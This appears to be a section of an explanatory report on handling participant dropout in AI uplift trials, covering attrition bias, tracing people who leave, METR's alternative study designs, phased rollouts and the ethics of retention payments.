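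The retention review also found moderate-certainty evidence that adding a diary to the usual follow-up reduced retention. Frequent surveys about progress and frustration in AI trials could also cause dropout, even though they help researchers adjust for it. Chat logs and staff records of each person's progress would require less effort from participants.

These results may not apply well to uplift studies. Most of the methods Cochrane reviewed were meant to get people to return postal questionnaires, and few to bring them back to a trial site. AI researchers could fill this gap cheaply by randomising retention methods within their own trials, for example by offering half of each arm a larger payment for the final test.

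Higher retention doesn't always mean less bias. If both arms of the invented trial lose 30 weak novices, the errors cancel. But if a bonus then keeps 20 of those novices in the AI arm and none in the control arm, overall retention rises from 70% to 80%, and the false 6-point harm appears. Researchers should check how a retention method affects each arm.

### Measuring people after they quit

People who stop using the chatbot or attending the course can still provide data. According to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, someone who refuses one measurement may agree to others if given the option. For example, a novice who won't return to the laboratory might still answer five questions by phone.

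Murphy, Gillies and Shiely (2023), in *How do trial teams plan for retention during the design stage*, examined 722 protocols for full-scale medical trials and found that only 13.7% had a plan for outcome data from people who stopped or departed from the treatment. Participants often don't know that their results still matter after they stop treatment. Of the 92 information leaflets examined in *Retention strategies are routinely communicated to potential trial participants*, only six explained why continued follow-up was important. One of them asked people to complete every assessment "even if you stop making use of the online sites". An uplift study could likewise ask participants to complete every assessment even if they stop using its chatbot.

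Researchers should also measure partial progress on fixed dates. In the cell culture task, success meant growing three generations of cells with more than 85% of them alive, and Hong and colleagues set an intermediate milestone of one generation with more than 70% alive. If researchers also tested everyone at the end of weeks 2, 4 and 6, a novice who left in week 5 would have two results to compare with everyone else's. The early comparisons would be nearly complete because few people would have left by then. The tests would take time away from practice, so they should be short.

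Researchers can briefly interview participants who leave to learn what they were working on, how it was going, and what would have persuaded them to stay. The last answer helps researchers estimate what would have happened if nobody had quit.

Studies should budget for tracing people who drop out, or a random sample of them if there are many, because their results can replace much of the guesswork in the final estimate. In the laboratory trial, paying $500 to each of the 25 people who left or missed too many sessions would have cost $12,500, less than 1% of the trial's $1.9 million budget, plus staff and laboratory time.

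### Why recruiting more people doesn't help

Researchers often plan for dropout by enrolling extra people. Several of the melanoma trials allowed for losses of 10% to 25%. To end up with 150 results after losing 20%, a trial has to enrol 188 people.

This restores the precision that dropout takes away, but the extra people leave for the same reasons as everyone else, so the bias remains. In the invented trial, a larger sample only makes the false 6-point harm more likely to look real:

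| People assigned to each arm | Margin of error | Chance of finding a statistically significant harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±16 points | 12% |
| 1,000 | ±5 points | 72% |

Tracing leavers works better. Suppose the researchers in the smaller trial measured a random half of the leavers in each arm. Adding them to the stayers with equal weight would reduce the false harm from 6 points to about 2.5. Counting each traced person twice, to also represent one who wasn't traced, would remove the rest on average.

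Murphy and colleagues note that enrolling more people costs more and exposes more of them to the trial's risks. In a biosecurity trial, it would also teach sensitive laboratory skills to more people.

### METR's six alternatives

After developers began withholding tasks and refusing to work without AI, METR listed six other ways to study AI's effect on programmers. Each reduces some losses but has its own problems.

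| Alternative | Losses it reduces | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | Refusals, withheld tasks and unfinished tasks | Says little about long projects |
| Observational data | Refusals, because nobody gives up AI | Heavy AI users differ from light users in other ways |
| Questionnaires | Refusals, because nobody gives up AI | People misjudge their gains, and many don't respond |
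| Fixed tasks | Withheld tasks | Tasks may not resemble developers' own work |
| Tests of AI working alone | All human dropout | Don't measure what people achieve with AI |
| Randomising developers instead of tasks | Some withheld tasks | More developers refuse, and estimates are less precise |

Higher pay is worth testing, because METR can't tell how much its pay cut contributed to the refusals. It could randomly offer new recruits either the old or the new rate, then compare how many join and how many tasks they withhold. But participants may want much more money to work without AI. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had to estimate the salaries. It also expects trials to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

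Questionnaires would be more informative if the answers had consequences. METR suggests asking people what payment they would accept to lose AI for a month, and then removing access with some probability. Respondents would have a reason to think carefully, because they might be held to the price they named. The answers would measure how much people value AI, which may differ from how much faster it makes them.

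If a study randomises developers instead of tasks, each developer uses AI for every task or for none, so nobody has a reason to withhold a task because it might be assigned to the no-AI condition. But developers would know their arm when they choose their work, and those with AI might pick larger tasks. Researchers would need to have developers list their tasks before assignment, or measure their total output. Dropout would also matter more. If METR had split its 57 developers into two arms, each person who quit would have removed between 3% and 4% of an arm.

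A short, well-paid experiment with fixed tasks looks like the best of these options for comparing people with and without AI. Everyone would get the same tasks, so researchers would know what each unfinished task involved and could score partial progress at the time limit. People could still refuse to take part, and the result would apply only to the chosen tasks.

### When few people will work without AI

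Comparing a newer AI with an older one, as METR did in a pilot with two Anthropic models, is less of a burden on participants. It is also useful to companies deciding whether to release a particular new model. According to METR's post on the laboratory trial, most of the costs of such a trial are fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once participants have joined. The post also suggests running a continuous trial that recruits new people as new models come out.

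To estimate the total effect of AI, researchers could combine such comparisons with an older trial that had an AI-free arm. If people worked 1.25 times as fast with the old model as without AI, and 1.4 times as fast with the new model as with the old one, the total speedup would be 1.25 × 1.4 = 1.75 times. This assumes that the people and tasks in the two trials were similar. The combined estimate also carries over any attrition bias in the older trial.

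A series of small steps can hide a large change, which an expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called a "boiling frog" problem. If each of five releases raises novices' success rate by 3 percentage points, no single comparison looks alarming, but the total increase is 15 points. Safety assessors therefore still need an occasional trial with an AI-free arm, perhaps with novices, who may depend less on AI for the task than professional programmers do.

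Another option is a phased rollout. Companies often can't give a new tool to everyone at once, so they could choose at random who gets it first. Nobody has to give up a tool they already use, and the later group only has to wait. Work records can supply outcomes for everyone who stays at the company, including people who would never volunteer for a trial. The comparison lasts only until the second group gets access, and some of that group may find the tool elsewhere. If managers give the tool to the most eager teams first, the early and late groups may differ from the start. Paskov and colleagues note that a rollout without deliberate randomisation can still be informative if something unrelated to people's ability or motivation, such as server capacity, determines the order.

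### The right to leave

Participants are free to withdraw at any time, which limits how hard researchers can try to keep them. *Research exploring monetary incentives for recruiting and retaining participants* (Mongelli, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ethical concerns about payment. It may lead people to take unreasonable risks, and it may attract mostly people on low incomes, who would then bear more than their share of the burden. Only 17 of the 145 studies reviewed in the paper examined ethical outcomes, such as whether money distorts people's decisions to take part.

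Paying participants to stay is acceptable as long as it doesn't punish them for leaving. *Participant retention in a fully remote trial of digital psychotherapy* reports that participants see payment as ethical and necessary for long-term retention. Suppose a 39-session trial pays $80 a session and holds back a $1,500 bonus until the last day. A novice who leaves in week 7 would lose the whole bonus even though she had done most of the work. Spreading the bonus across the sessions would add about $38 to each, and she would lose only the pay for sessions she didn't attend. Mongelli and colleagues cite a five-year medical trial that paid by the visit, at $10 to $75 each, up to a total of $1,000.

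Researchers should accept that spreading out the payment may retain fewer people in the final weeks. They can still offer everyone, including those who left, the same fee for the final test. At enrolment, they should explain that stopping use of the AI, stopping attendance, and ending all contact are separate choices. If a participant ends all contact, researchers can't invite her to the final test, and her result stays missing.
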